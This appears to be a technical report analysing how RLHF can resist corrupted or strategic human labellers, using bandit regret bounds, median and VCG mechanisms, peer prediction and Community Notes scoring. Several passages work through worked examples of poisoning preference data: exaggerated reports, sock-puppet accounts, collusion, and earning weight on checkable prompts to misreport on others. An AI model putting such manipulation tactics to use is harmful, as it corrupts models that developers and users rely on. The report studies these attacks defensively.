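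With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.1, a comparison with $u=0.05$ gets full weight and one with $u=0.5$ gets a weight of 0.2. In the proof, a single false label then contributes at most $\tau$ to the error of the estimate, so $C$ of them contribute at most $\sqrt{d/\kappa}$, no more than ordinary noise contributes. However, the system also learns less from genuine labels on unfamiliar comparisons.

The number $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. For the Bradley–Terry formula it is about 0.105 if scores lie between −1 and 1, and about 0.018 if they lie between −2 and 2. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is at most of order

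$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa}+\frac{dC}{\kappa}.$$

Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better for every such curve. For the Bradley–Terry curve, their second algorithm removes $\kappa$ from the $\sqrt T$ term. The $C$ term still depends on $\kappa$, because the adversary may flip labels exactly where the slope is smallest.

A bound that adds $C$ to $\sqrt T$ is much better than one that multiplies them, as the bounds for some earlier bandit algorithms do. With 10,000 rounds and 100 false labels, ignoring other factors, $C+\sqrt T$ is 200, while $C\sqrt T$ is 10,000, or 1 per round.

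### When the budget is too large

The developer has to choose the threshold $\tau$ without knowing how many labels are false. In Di and colleagues' method, he picks a tolerance $\bar C$ in advance. If the true number of false labels is at most $\bar C$, the bound holds with $\bar C$ in place of $C$. If it exceeds $\bar C$, the theorem guarantees nothing better than linear regret. A tolerance of about $\sqrt T$ does not change the order of the regret. According to Di and colleagues, earlier work on a related bandit problem showed that an algorithm cannot tolerate much more than this and still be near-optimal when nobody cheats.

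A tolerance of $\sqrt T$ is small. If each of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts had produced one comparison, the tolerance would have been 182 labels. If the 40 contractors had shared the work equally, each would have given 825 labels, so one malicious contractor could have exceeded the tolerance more than four times over. The developer could set $\bar C$ to 825 instead, but the bound would then be nearly three times as large even if every contractor was honest.

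A fixed share of malicious labellers also makes $C$ grow with $T$. The next table shows the case where one label in 40 is false, again leaving out the other factors.

| Rounds | √T | C | Sum per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 25 | 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 250 | 0.035 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 2,500 | 0.028 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.026 |

The figure per round stays at or above 0.025 however long the system runs. Regret is sublinear only if the fraction of labels that are false keeps shrinking. This might happen if a few attackers act once and leave, but it is an odd assumption about a stable workforce that includes one malicious labeller.

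The omitted factors weaken the bound further. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the system can lose at most 4 per round. With ten features, the term $dC/\kappa$ reaches 4 per round when about 4% of labels are false. With 1,000 features, the term $d\sqrt T/\kappa$ exceeds 4 per round for the first 5.7 million rounds, even without an adversary. These figures are rough because they still leave out constants and logarithms, but they suggest that the bound guarantees little for a reward model with many features.

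Newer work relaxes other assumptions. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) allows labels to arrive late as well as corrupted. In its simulations, the new algorithm had lower regret than the algorithms it was compared with, though the experiment that varied the budget tested only values of 10, 15 and 20. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) lets an adversary change the true rewards from round to round as well as corrupt the observations. Its algorithm is given the budget in advance and learns from numerical rewards rather than comparisons.

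### Many imperfect sources

The dueling bandit receives one label per pair. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, ask how much it helps to collect several. In each of $K$ episodes, the current model produces an output, a fixed reference model produces another, and $M$ sources each say which is better. A source may be a labeller, a reward model or a simple rule. The researchers imagine an ideal judge who prefers the current model's output with probability $p_k^*$ in episode $k$, and they limit how far each source may depart from him:

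$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|p_k^m-p_k^*\right|\le\omega\qquad\text{for every source } m.$$

Here $p_k^m$ is the probability that source $m$ prefers the current model's output. This budget covers lasting bias as well as deliberate falsehood. Regret is the probability that the ideal judge prefers the best model to the reference model, minus the same probability for the current model, summed over all episodes.

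Shi and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the problem's complexity. This rate applies when the system knows how its environment responds to its actions, as it does when a language model writes a single answer. If it must learn those responses, regret includes a term of order $\sqrt K$ that extra sources do not reduce, since they all judge the same outputs.

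Extra sources help only while $\omega$ is below about $\sqrt{K/M}$. With 10,000 episodes and 25 sources, that limit is 20, which allows each source's probabilities to differ from the ideal judge's by only 0.002 on average. Human labellers are surely much less exact, so in practice the $\omega$ term would dominate and hiring more of them would not improve the bound.

An example shows why no algorithm can avoid the $\omega$ term. Suppose one of two possible answers beats the reference with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.50, and every source labels by tossing a fair coin. Each source is then off by at most 0.05 per episode, or 500 over 10,000 episodes, which a budget of 500 allows. The labels carry no information about which answer is better. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, any system chooses the worse one half the time on average, so its expected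 regret is 250, regardless of how many such sources it has.

Shi and colleagues prove that a standard algorithm that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt K$. With 10,000 episodes, 25 sources and $\omega=10$, this rate gives 1,000, compared with 30 for the rate of their own algorithm. Their algorithm avoids the higher regret by giving less weight to episodes in which it is uncertain, much as Di and colleagues' algorithm does for comparisons. Both algorithms are hard to apply to language models because they assume that the system can search all possible choices for the best one.

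The algorithm weights episodes but gives every source equal weight within each one, so a source that always lies has as much influence at the end as at the beginning. Suppose 39 sources match the ideal judge and one is off by 0.5 in each of 10,000 episodes. The budget $\omega$ has to cover the worst source, so it is 5,000 and the guarantee is almost worthless. The proof uses only the average deviation across sources, which is 125 here, so Shi and colleagues could have stated a stronger result. But this average still grows in proportion to the number of episodes. With verified outcomes, reweighting the sources would shrink the liar's share of the weight towards zero.

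Shi and colleagues' guarantee, like Di and colleagues', requires the developer to guess an upper limit for $\omega$ and fails if the guess is too low. It also assumes that, for any given pair of outputs, the sources' random errors are independent. False identities break this assumption. If one person gives the same answer from 25 accounts, the system has one independent label rather than 25, but a developer who counts accounts would set $M=25$ and expect the $\sqrt{K/M}$ term to be a fifth of its true size.

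## Labellers who want to change the model's behaviour

Most of the truthful rules described so far assume that labellers want weight. A labeller who wants a particular kind of model values weight only as a way to get that model, so he will give up some weight if a false report moves the training label far enough.

Suppose five labellers have equal weight. One thinks response A has a 0.8 probability of being better, and the other four put it at 0.4. If everyone is honest, the training label is 0.48. If the first labeller reports 1 instead, the label rises to 0.52, which is closer to his belief. Under Hao and Duan's linear update, this exaggeration adds 0.04 to his expected quadratic loss. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.05, which suits about 570 planned rounds, he can expect to lose an extra 0.2% of his weight as a result.

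Losing 0.2% of his weight lowers his share from 0.2 to about 0.1997. In a later round with the same beliefs, the smaller share moves the label 0.00013 away from the value he wants. About 310 such rounds would cancel the 0.04 he gained. A labeller who expects to stay for 100 rounds therefore does better by exaggerating, and one who is about to leave has no future influence to lose.

A labeller who stays longer does best to exaggerate less, but a small enough exaggeration always benefits him, because the label moves in proportion to his exaggeration while his expected loss of weight grows with its square. If he has 570 rounds ahead of him and reports honestly after the first, his best first report is about 0.85. The mechanism does restrain a labeller who always reports 1, because after 570 rounds he can expect to have lost about two thirds of the weight he would have kept by reporting honestly.

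A larger $\alpha$ would lower a labeller's weight more for each exaggeration, but $\alpha$ must be small to keep regret low over many rounds. At the recommended value of 0.012 for five labellers and 10,000 rounds, reporting 1 instead of 0.8 lowers a labeller's weight by only 0.05%.

### Labellers who care about the finished model

Kleine Buening and colleagues use neither weights nor verified outcomes. In their model, $k$ labellers each judge $n$ pairs of responses, and the developer then trains the model once. Every response has $d$ known features, such as warmth or precision. A labeller's reward for a response is the sum of these features, each weighted by the strength of his preference for it. He wants the trained model to earn a high reward from him, while the developer wants the highest average reward across all labellers.

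An honest labeller chooses between responses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that follow from the strengths he truly assigns to them. A dishonest one answers as if he had assigned different strengths. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't let him flip individual answers afterwards, because they want to keep strategic misreporting separate from the correction of random errors. For training to be strategyproof, answering honestly must be each labeller's best choice, whatever the others do.

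A natural method is to estimate everyone's strengths from their answers, add up the rewards, and train the model to maximise the total. The next table shows how this can fail, using an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues in which Ann cares only about warmth and Ben only about precision.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ann's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
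| Ben's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if Ann pretends to dislike precision | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, the model writes A. Ann prefers B, so she answers as if she disliked precision as much as she likes warmth. She then appears to place no value on A, and the model writes B. MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller, can be manipulated in the same way. If Ben gave half a point to each feature, it would choose A if both were honest, but Ann could again get B by pretending to dislike precision.

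Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic labeller can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose four labellers each have a strength of 1 for accuracy. A fifth cares only about another feature, of which response B has 0.01 units. Response A has 0.99 units of accuracy, so it is worth 3.96 in total, while B is worth 0.01. B also has one unit of a feature that nobody cares about. If the fifth labeller pretends to have a strength of 4 for that feature, B appears to be worth 4 and wins.

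This attack works because he can report a preference as strong as those of the other four combined. A developer could prevent it by rescaling everyone's preference strengths to the same overall size. Rescaling would not stop Ann, whose lie would still make B win by 0.53 to 0.50.

### The cost of ruling out manipulation

A method can be strategyproof and still produce a very poor model. Suppose there are five labellers and six possible responses. Each labeller has a different favourite, which they value at 1, and they value the sixth response at 0.99 and the other four at almost nothing. The sixth response has a total reward of 4.95, while each favourite has a total of about 1.

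The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting, applies when there are at least three possible winners and voters may rank them in any order. It shows that the only deterministic rule under which nobody ever gains by lying is a dictatorship, which always picks one fixed voter's favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues give each response its own feature, which turns any voting problem into a training problem. Strategyproof training must then either follow one labeller or choose between two responses fixed in advance. In the example, following one labeller gives a total of about 1 instead of 4.95. With $k$ labellers, the total can be just over $1/k$ of the best possible, and collecting more comparisons does not help.

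A developer could instead pick a labeller at random and follow him, a rule known as random dictatorship. This is also strategyproof, but in the example it never picks the shared second choice, so the total is again about 1. If rewards are never negative, the rule cannot do much worse than that, because each labeller gets his favourite with probability at least $1/k$, which makes the expected total at least $1/k$ of the best possible total.

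Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the $k$-fold limit to all randomised methods, but this part of their proof looks incomplete. It relies on a later theorem by Allan Gibbard about rules that reward honesty for every strength of preference consistent with a ranking, but their construction fixes those strengths. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, describing all strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected reward is still an open problem, even with finitely many options.

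### When the median is truthful

The impossibility result depends on labellers being able to rank the outcomes in any order. A simpler case is a single training label between 0 and 1, where each labeller wants the label to match their belief and likes it less the further it is from that belief in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Under them, labellers can't gain by misreporting their beliefs if the label is set to the median report.

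Suppose the reports are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the label is their median, 0.5. The labeller who reports 0.8 would like a higher label, but reporting 1 would leave the median unchanged, and reporting less than 0.5 would lower it.

Groups of labellers cannot gain by misreporting together either. To raise the median, at least one labeller who reported 0.5 or less would have to report more, and a higher median would leave that labeller worse off. Hao and Duan trace this result to Hervé Moulin, who published it in 1980.

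In their first paper, Hao and Duan claimed that the median is untruthful when labellers want their own report to be selected. They do not repeat this claim in their 2026 paper, where they object only to the median's linear regret.

Under the median, a labeller truthfully reports the label he wants, which may differ from his belief. Someone whose belief is 0.8 but who wants the model to favour A as strongly as possible will report 1. His report affects the median no more than any other report above it, but it doesn't reveal what he knows.

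A developer with verified outcomes could combine the median with reweighting. The developer would update the weights by the linear rule and use the weighted median, the point with half the total weight on either side, as the label. Labellers who want labels close to their beliefs would then have little reason to lie, because honest reports get them the closest label they can achieve in the current round and maximise their expected weight in the next.

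The price is a weaker guarantee. If the outcome is 1, at least half the weight belongs to labellers whose reports are no higher than the median, so the median's loss is at most twice the weighted average of their losses. Together with the earlier bound on that average, this gives

$$L\;\le\;2L^*+6\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}},$$

where $L$ is the system's total loss and $L^*$ is the best labeller's. The system could therefore do up to twice as badly as the best labeller in the long run. This is a small cost if he is nearly always right and a large one if he is often unsure.

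### The pessimistic median

A finished model has many features, so there is no single scale on which to take a median. Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), takes a separate median for each feature and allows for errors in estimating the labellers' strengths.

1. For each labeller, it finds the strengths that make his answers most probable.
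2. It draws a region around this estimate that very probably contains the strengths he used when answering. The width of the region shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from logarithms.
3. It picks one point from each labeller's region and takes the median strength for every feature. It considers all possible picks, which gives a set of candidate medians.
4. It scores each possible model by the lowest reward that any candidate median gives it.
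5. It returns the model with the highest score.

Using the lowest reward in step 4 is the "pessimistic" part. It keeps the algorithm from choosing a model that looks good only because the labellers saw few responses like the ones it writes.

The truthfulness proof assumes that the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best model then maximizes every feature with a positive median and minimizes every feature with a negative one, so a majority vote in effect decides each feature. If Ann likes warmth and its median is positive, she already has what she wants. If the median is negative, it stays negative even if she exaggerates how much she likes warmth. Honesty is therefore exactly optimal when the estimates are perfect.

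The assumption excludes trade-offs, which are common in practice (a more detailed answer is usually less concise). Suppose the model can write only responses A and B from the table, and three labellers have these strengths.

| | Warmth | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cora | 0.6 | 0 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Using the medians, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.45, so the model writes A. If Ann pretends not to care about precision, the median for precision falls to 0 and B wins by 0.45 to 0.30. Her true reward rises from 0.70 to 0.75, while the total for all three falls from 1.75 to about 1.58.

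When the algorithm has to estimate strengths from a limited number of answers, it is only approximately strategyproof. A labeller can gain at most an amount of order

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

by lying, leaving out logarithms. The number $\kappa_i$ is large if the pairs he judged reveal little about some feature that a finished model might have. They must cover every model that could result, because the other labellers might push the outcome in any direction. He cannot change $\kappa_i$ himself, since the developer chooses the pairs.

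Labellers still have some incentive to exaggerate. A labeller who mildly likes a feature may pretend to like it more, in case an estimation error makes his preference look negative. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this is harmless because it only helps the algorithm get the direction of his preference right.

They also prove that the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

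$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where the second term also includes a factor for how well the data cover the best model. With ten features and InstructGPT's 40 contractors judging 825 pairs each, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 4.4, ignoring the other factors. Each contractor would have to judge 64,000 pairs to bring the second term down to 0.5. The factor $k$ is probably avoidable. The proof changes one labeller's strengths at a time and adds up the effects, but a median can never move further than the largest change in any single report.

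The first term has a more serious problem, because it relies on a claim that the median strength approaches the average as the number of labellers grows. This is true for symmetric distributions but not in general. Suppose 60% of labellers mildly dislike a feature, with a strength of −0.1, and 40% like it with a strength of 1. The average is 0.34, but the median is −0.1 however many labellers there are. The algorithm therefore minimises the feature, although maximising it would give the highest average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues' claim that the algorithm converges to the optimal model needs an extra assumption, such as symmetry.

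Like the simple median, the algorithm gives every account equal weight, so a person who controls more than half of the accounts can decide every feature. If outcomes were verified, false reports would gradually reduce the weight of those accounts.

### Voting on each prompt

Wojtowicz and colleagues make training strategyproof in another way, by using which response each labeller prefers but not how strongly he prefers it. Labellers vote on each prompt, under a rule where extra support for a response can never make it less likely. If a labeller's total reward is the sum of his rewards on the separate prompts, he has no reason to vote against his preference on any of them. Unlike the pessimistic median, this method doesn't require features that the developer can adjust independently. But the proof assumes that the developer already knows which response each labeller says he prefers on every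 prompt the model will face.

One rule of this kind is to choose a random labeller for each prompt and follow that labeller's preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the expected rewards of this lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer does not need a separate model for each labeller.

They also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, comes close to this rule. If the training prompts are representative of those the model will face, the trained model gives everyone the same expected reward as picking a random labeller for each prompt and copying his label. This is strategyproof in the limit where labellers always choose the response they prefer, because they then have nothing to exaggerate. But a labeller who slightly prefers A and would honestly choose it 60% of the time can gain by choosing it every time.

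Kleine Buening and colleagues found that existing methods are not strategyproof, but the methods they analyse estimate how strong each labeller's preferences are, so a labeller can gain by exaggerating. Simply pooling firm choices does not have this problem.

Ignoring the strength of preferences can greatly reduce the total reward, however. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 1 point each, and a tenth prefers B by 100 points. Compared with tossing a coin, always choosing B raises the total reward by 45.5. Following a random person lowers it by 36.4 on average, because nine of the ten people choose A. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case, random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total. The earlier guarantee of $1/k$ fails here because people can now be worse off than under a coin toss.

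The loss was limited in the researchers' tests on four datasets of human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in strength. In the language model data, which came from 2,387 labellers, some people did worse than they would have under a coin toss, but this also happened when the model maximised total reward. The researchers estimated everyone's preferences from existing answers, so the tests measure the loss from using a strategyproof rule, not whether people would answer honestly under it.

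### Charging labellers for their influence

Payments can make labellers report honestly while still letting the strength of their preferences count. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies labellers who report probabilities and want the combined label to be close to their own belief.

One aggregation rule takes the lowest probability any labeller gives to each response and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are two responses, A and B. If one labeller gives A a probability of 0.6 and all the others give it 0.2, the combined probability of A is one third. By reporting 13/15 (about 0.87) instead, the first labeller can raise it to exactly 0.6, regardless of how many others disagree.

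Their remedy is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which economists developed for auctions and public projects. The system chooses the label $\bar p$ that minimises the total distance to all reports, and charges each labeller for the harm his report does to the others:

$$c_i=\sum_{j\ne i}d(p_j,\bar p)-\min_{p}\sum_{j\ne i}d(p_j,p).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between a report and the label. The first sum is the others' total distance from the actual label, and the second is what that total would have been if labeller $i$ had not taken part. A labeller who doesn't change the label pays nothing.

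With squared distance, the best label is the plain average of the reports. The next table uses the earlier example, in which one labeller believes 0.8 and the other four report 0.4. That labeller wants to minimise the sum of his charge and the distance between his belief and the label.

| His report | Label | Squared distance from his belief | Charge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.1296 | 0.0064 | 0.1360 |
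| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.1024 | 0.0256 | 0.1280 |
| 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.0784 | 0.0576 | 0.1360 |

Reporting 1 brings the label closer to his belief but more than doubles his charge, so he does best by reporting honestly. Park and colleagues prove that honest reporting is always best under this mechanism, whatever the others report, and that the resulting label minimises everyone's total distance from it. The same method can use other distance measures to produce other averages, such as the geometric mean. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes similar proposals for combining whole reward models.

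The proof assumes that the developer knows how much money a labeller would give up to bring the label closer to his belief. If the labeller in the table cares twice as much as the formula assumes, his sum falls from 0.2304 when he reports 0.8 to 0.2144 when he reports 1, so he exaggerates. The standard charge is therefore least likely to deter the people who care most about changing the model and have the most reason to lie.

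Labellers can also get around the charges by working together. Suppose two labellers believe 0.8 and three believe 0.4. If everyone is honest, the sum of distance and charge is 0.072 for each of the two. If both report 1, the sum falls to 0.058, because each one's exaggeration makes the other's influence look less harmful. Labellers can't gain by colluding in this way when their reports are combined by taking the median.

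Charging people for their opinions is also awkward. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as a tax, or that an AI company could adjust labellers' pay. A company could also pay labellers a fixed fee so that nobody loses money overall, as long as the fee doesn't depend on their reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and Hao and Duan object to the cost of settling a payment for every query.

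A developer has to decide which motive worries him most, because each mechanism protects against a different one.

| Labeller's goal | Mechanism | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight in later rounds | Linear update | Honest reports and regret of order √T | Verified outcomes, independent rounds |
| A label close to his belief | Median | Honest reports, even from groups | Single-peaked preferences |
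| A label close to his belief, at low cost to himself | Charges for harm to others | Honest reports and the smallest total distance | Known value of distance in money, no collusion |
| A model that suits him | Pessimistic median | Gain from lying shrinks as 1/√n | Rewards linear in known features, no trade-offs between features, well-chosen comparisons |
| A model that suits him | Vote on each prompt | Honest votes | Rewards linear in known features, known preferences and prompts |

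## Where the standard of accuracy comes from

Every rule that reweights labellers by accuracy needs an answer to score them against. So far, this report has assumed that a verified outcome arrives at the end of each round. In practice, a developer has to obtain that outcome, and for many comparisons between two responses it is unclear whether a correct answer exists.

### Checking against later evidence

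In 2024, Hao and Duan used customers' experience with the newly trained model as the outcome for judging accuracy. Their example task was summarising Reddit posts, and readers can reasonably prefer different summaries of the same post.

The paper does not specify how to turn many customers' experiences into one outcome, and the choice affects what a labeller should report. Suppose 60% of customers prefer response A. If the outcome is the majority's preference, it is 1, and a labeller should report how sure he is that most customers prefer A. If the outcome is the preference of one customer picked at random, his best report is 0.6. In both cases his weight depends on how well he forecasts customers' preferences. A labeller who prefers B but knows the customers well will report a number above 0.5, which is honest under the mechanism.

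By 2026 Hao and Duan had moved to tasks about physical facts that can be checked later. The road sensors in the navigation example belong to California's Performance Measurement System, which gathers data from nearly 40,000 detectors and passes them to outside companies only after a delay. In the other task, phone users report whether a radio channel is free, and the operator can check later by decoding the licensed user's acknowledgement packets or consulting a database of spectrum use. Hao and Duan write that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks, such as those on Amazon Mechanical Turk, have no such check. Comparing two chatbot answers is usually one of these ordinary tasks, so the better-founded version of the mechanism applies to much less of labellers' work.

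The developer could instead wait one update cycle for the sensor data and train on the correct answers rather than on reports. Reweighting is worth the trouble if that delay is a problem, or if he can check only some of the prompts. If he can check only some, he could verify a random 5% and score every labeller on those. As long as labellers can't tell which prompts he will check, every report is equally likely to count, and a labeller who wants weight still does best by being honest. But labellers often can tell, because a developer can check code by running it and has no similar test for a poem. Someone who wants to change the model could then earn weight by reporting honestly on code and use it to misreport on poems.

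### When the check is sometimes wrong

Sensors fail, and Hao and Duan prove that their mechanism tolerates some errors. Suppose the recorded outcome is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one half. A labeller with belief $b$ then expects the record to show a 1 with probability

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,b+\varepsilon,$$

and this is his best report. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and he believes 0.8, he reports 0.74. His report never moves by more than $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely, but the limit also holds when they are not. If the detectors miss 10% of traffic jams and never invent one, he reports 0.72.

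The average regret per round rises by at most $2\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R(T)]}{T}\;\le\;3\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}+2\varepsilon .$$

The extra term doesn't shrink with time, so regret may grow linearly. With five labellers and an error rate of 5%, the bound becomes better than always answering 0.5 after 322 rounds instead of 116. If the error rate is 12.5% or more, the bound never becomes better than always answering 0.5.

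Errors in recorded outcomes hurt confident labellers most. Suppose one labeller always reports 0.5, and another is always certain and is right 80% of the time. Their true losses are 0.25 and 0.20. If 10% of recorded outcomes are wrong, their measured losses are 0.25 and 0.26, and influence shifts to the uninformative labeller. The confident labeller can prevent this by reporting 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, which lowers his measured loss to about 0.22, so a small misreport improves the system's choice of labeller in this case.

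A developer who knows the error rate can avoid the problem by correcting the loss. Writing $\tilde o$ for the recorded outcome, he scores each report $p$ by

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(p-\tilde o)^2-\varepsilon\,(p-1+\tilde o)^2}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss against the true outcome, so the labeller again does best by reporting his belief, and the two labellers above average 0.25 and 0.20. Individual scores can fall slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, which makes the constants in the regret bound a little worse. Hao and Duan leave the loss uncorrected.

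Their result assumes that errors are independent across prompts and independent of what labellers report. Real faults tend to recur. Suppose the detector on one road in twenty is broken and always shows clear traffic. A driver who knows this and is stuck in a jam there does best by reporting that the road is clear, so his report moves by 1 rather than 0.05. The $2\varepsilon$ limit still holds for regret against reports, because it depends only on how many outcomes are wrong in total. But the model learns a false answer about that road every time. Customers' choices can also be wrong in a consistent way. If customers tend to prefer longer answers whether or not these are better, labellers with the same habit gain weight for it.

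### Agreement with other labellers

If no later evidence is available, the developer can look at how often labellers agree. The standard method goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. In its simplest form, each labeller $i$ is right with an unknown probability $a_i$, and the labellers' mistakes are independent given the correct answer. The developer uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the accuracies.

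1. It starts by assuming that everyone is right, say, 80% of the time.
2. For each pair of responses, it works out how probable it is that A is better, given the labels and the assumed accuracies.
3. It re-estimates each labeller's accuracy as the expected share of his labels that are right.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

This can find a good labeller without any verified outcome. Suppose three labellers are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The first agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while the other two agree with each other on only 52%. If $A_{ij}$ is the rate at which labellers $i$ and $j$ agree, then

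$$2A_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

The three agreement rates therefore give $(2a_1-1)^2=0.16\times0.16/0.04=0.64$, so the first labeller's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1. If it is 0.9, a majority vote of the three is right 79% of the time, less often than the first labeller alone.

Agreement rates can't show whether a labeller is right 90% or 10% of the time, because the labels would look the same if every correct answer were reversed and every accuracy $a_i$ replaced by $1-a_i$. EM arrives at one of the two explanations because it starts from the assumption that labellers are usually right.

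The method also needs labellers' mistakes to be independent. Suppose the second and third labellers are one person with two accounts. The accounts agree on every pair, so the same formula estimates their accuracy at 100%, although the person is right only 60% of the time. Everyone else is then measured by how often they agree with that person, which puts the good labeller's accuracy at 58%.

Hao and Duan prove two results against EM. The first is that a labeller gets more credit by joining the majority. Suppose five labellers each have an assumed accuracy of 0.8, and four of them choose A. If the fifth also chooses A, EM assigns a probability of 0.999 to A being the better response and credits him with 0.999 of a correct answer. If he chooses B, the probability is still 0.985, and he gets credit for only 0.015.

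Their proof compares a labeller who always answers 1 with one who picks his answer at random according to his belief. This is an odd notion of honesty, since someone who believes A is better with probability 0.9 and always chooses A isn't really lying. But the same calculation covers a labeller who puts that probability at 0.2 and still gains by choosing A because he expects the others to choose it. Often he won't expect that. If he thinks the others are each right 80% of the time, he expects any one of them to choose A only 32% of the time, so his honest answer is also the one more likely to match theirs. The pressure to conform falls on a labeller who thinks the majority is about to make a mistake, which is when the developer most needs to hear his dissent.

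Second, a wrong majority can determine the estimate. Suppose one labeller is always right and four are always wrong. EM's first pass gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.985. EM then raises its estimate of the four labellers' accuracy to about 0.985 and lowers its estimate for the other labeller to about 0.015, and later passes make these estimates more extreme. The system is completely wrong in every round, so its regret after $T$ rounds is $T$. With verified outcomes, the linear update took most of the weight away from the same four labellers in 36 rounds.

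### Peer prediction and the truth serum

Scoring by agreement penalises anyone who has seen something unusual. Economists have designed scores that use other people's reports but still reward honest dissent. Hao and Duan mention two early ones, Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) and Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's peer prediction (2005), but set them aside because they were built for single decisions and have no regret guarantees.

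Peer prediction uses a labeller's answer to predict what another labeller will say. Suppose everyone knows that A is the better response in 90% of pairs, and that each labeller's own impression is right 80% of the time. A labeller whose impression favours A expects a randomly chosen peer to favour A with probability 0.78. If his impression favours B, that probability is 0.62. The system turns his answer into the matching forecast and scores that forecast by quadratic loss against the peer's answer.

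A labeller whose impression favours B still thinks a peer will probably say A, so under a score for agreement he would say A too. Under peer prediction, his expected loss is 0.237 if he says B, which gives him the forecast he believes, 0.62, and 0.265 if he says A, which gives him a forecast of 0.78. He therefore does best by being honest, provided that his peer is too.

That proviso is the main weakness. If every labeller always says A without reading the responses, each one's loss is only 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 when all are honest. No labeller gains by being the only one to deviate, so this is a second equilibrium, and it takes less effort and pays better than honesty. Labellers paid a low rate per comparison could drift into it without talking to each other. The developer must also know the 0.78 and the 0.62 in advance.

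The truth serum removes the need for those numbers by asking a second question: what share of labellers will choose each response? It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An answer's score is

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share who chose it}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}} .$$

A labeller whose impression favours B predicts that 38% of people will choose B, while one whose impression favours A predicts 22%. People who favour B therefore expect others to underestimate how common their view is. With many honest labellers and the numbers above, someone whose impression favours B expects a score of about 0.13 for reporting B and −0.31 for reporting A.

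If everyone always says A and predicts that everyone will, the score is $\ln 1=0$, whereas honest labellers average about 0.06. A separate part of the truth serum penalises wrong predictions and reduces this advantage, but honesty still scores higher as long as that part has less weight than the first. No such adjustment can remove one other equilibrium, in which everyone swaps A and B in both their labels and their predictions. All the scores are then the same as under honesty. Dawid and Skene's method has the same ambiguity, and resolving it takes at least some outside evidence.

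A developer could use either kind of score to update the labellers' weights. The regret bound would then compare the system with the labeller who best predicts other labellers, and that labeller may not be the best judge of the responses.

### How Community Notes scores its raters

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, scores many raters without a known correct answer to compare their ratings against. Users write short notes on misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, a note becomes public if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. X publishes the algorithm and the data.

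The algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n .$$

As *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains, $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how lenient the rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is large when the rater and the note are on the same side. The algorithm fits all these numbers to the ratings and publishes a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

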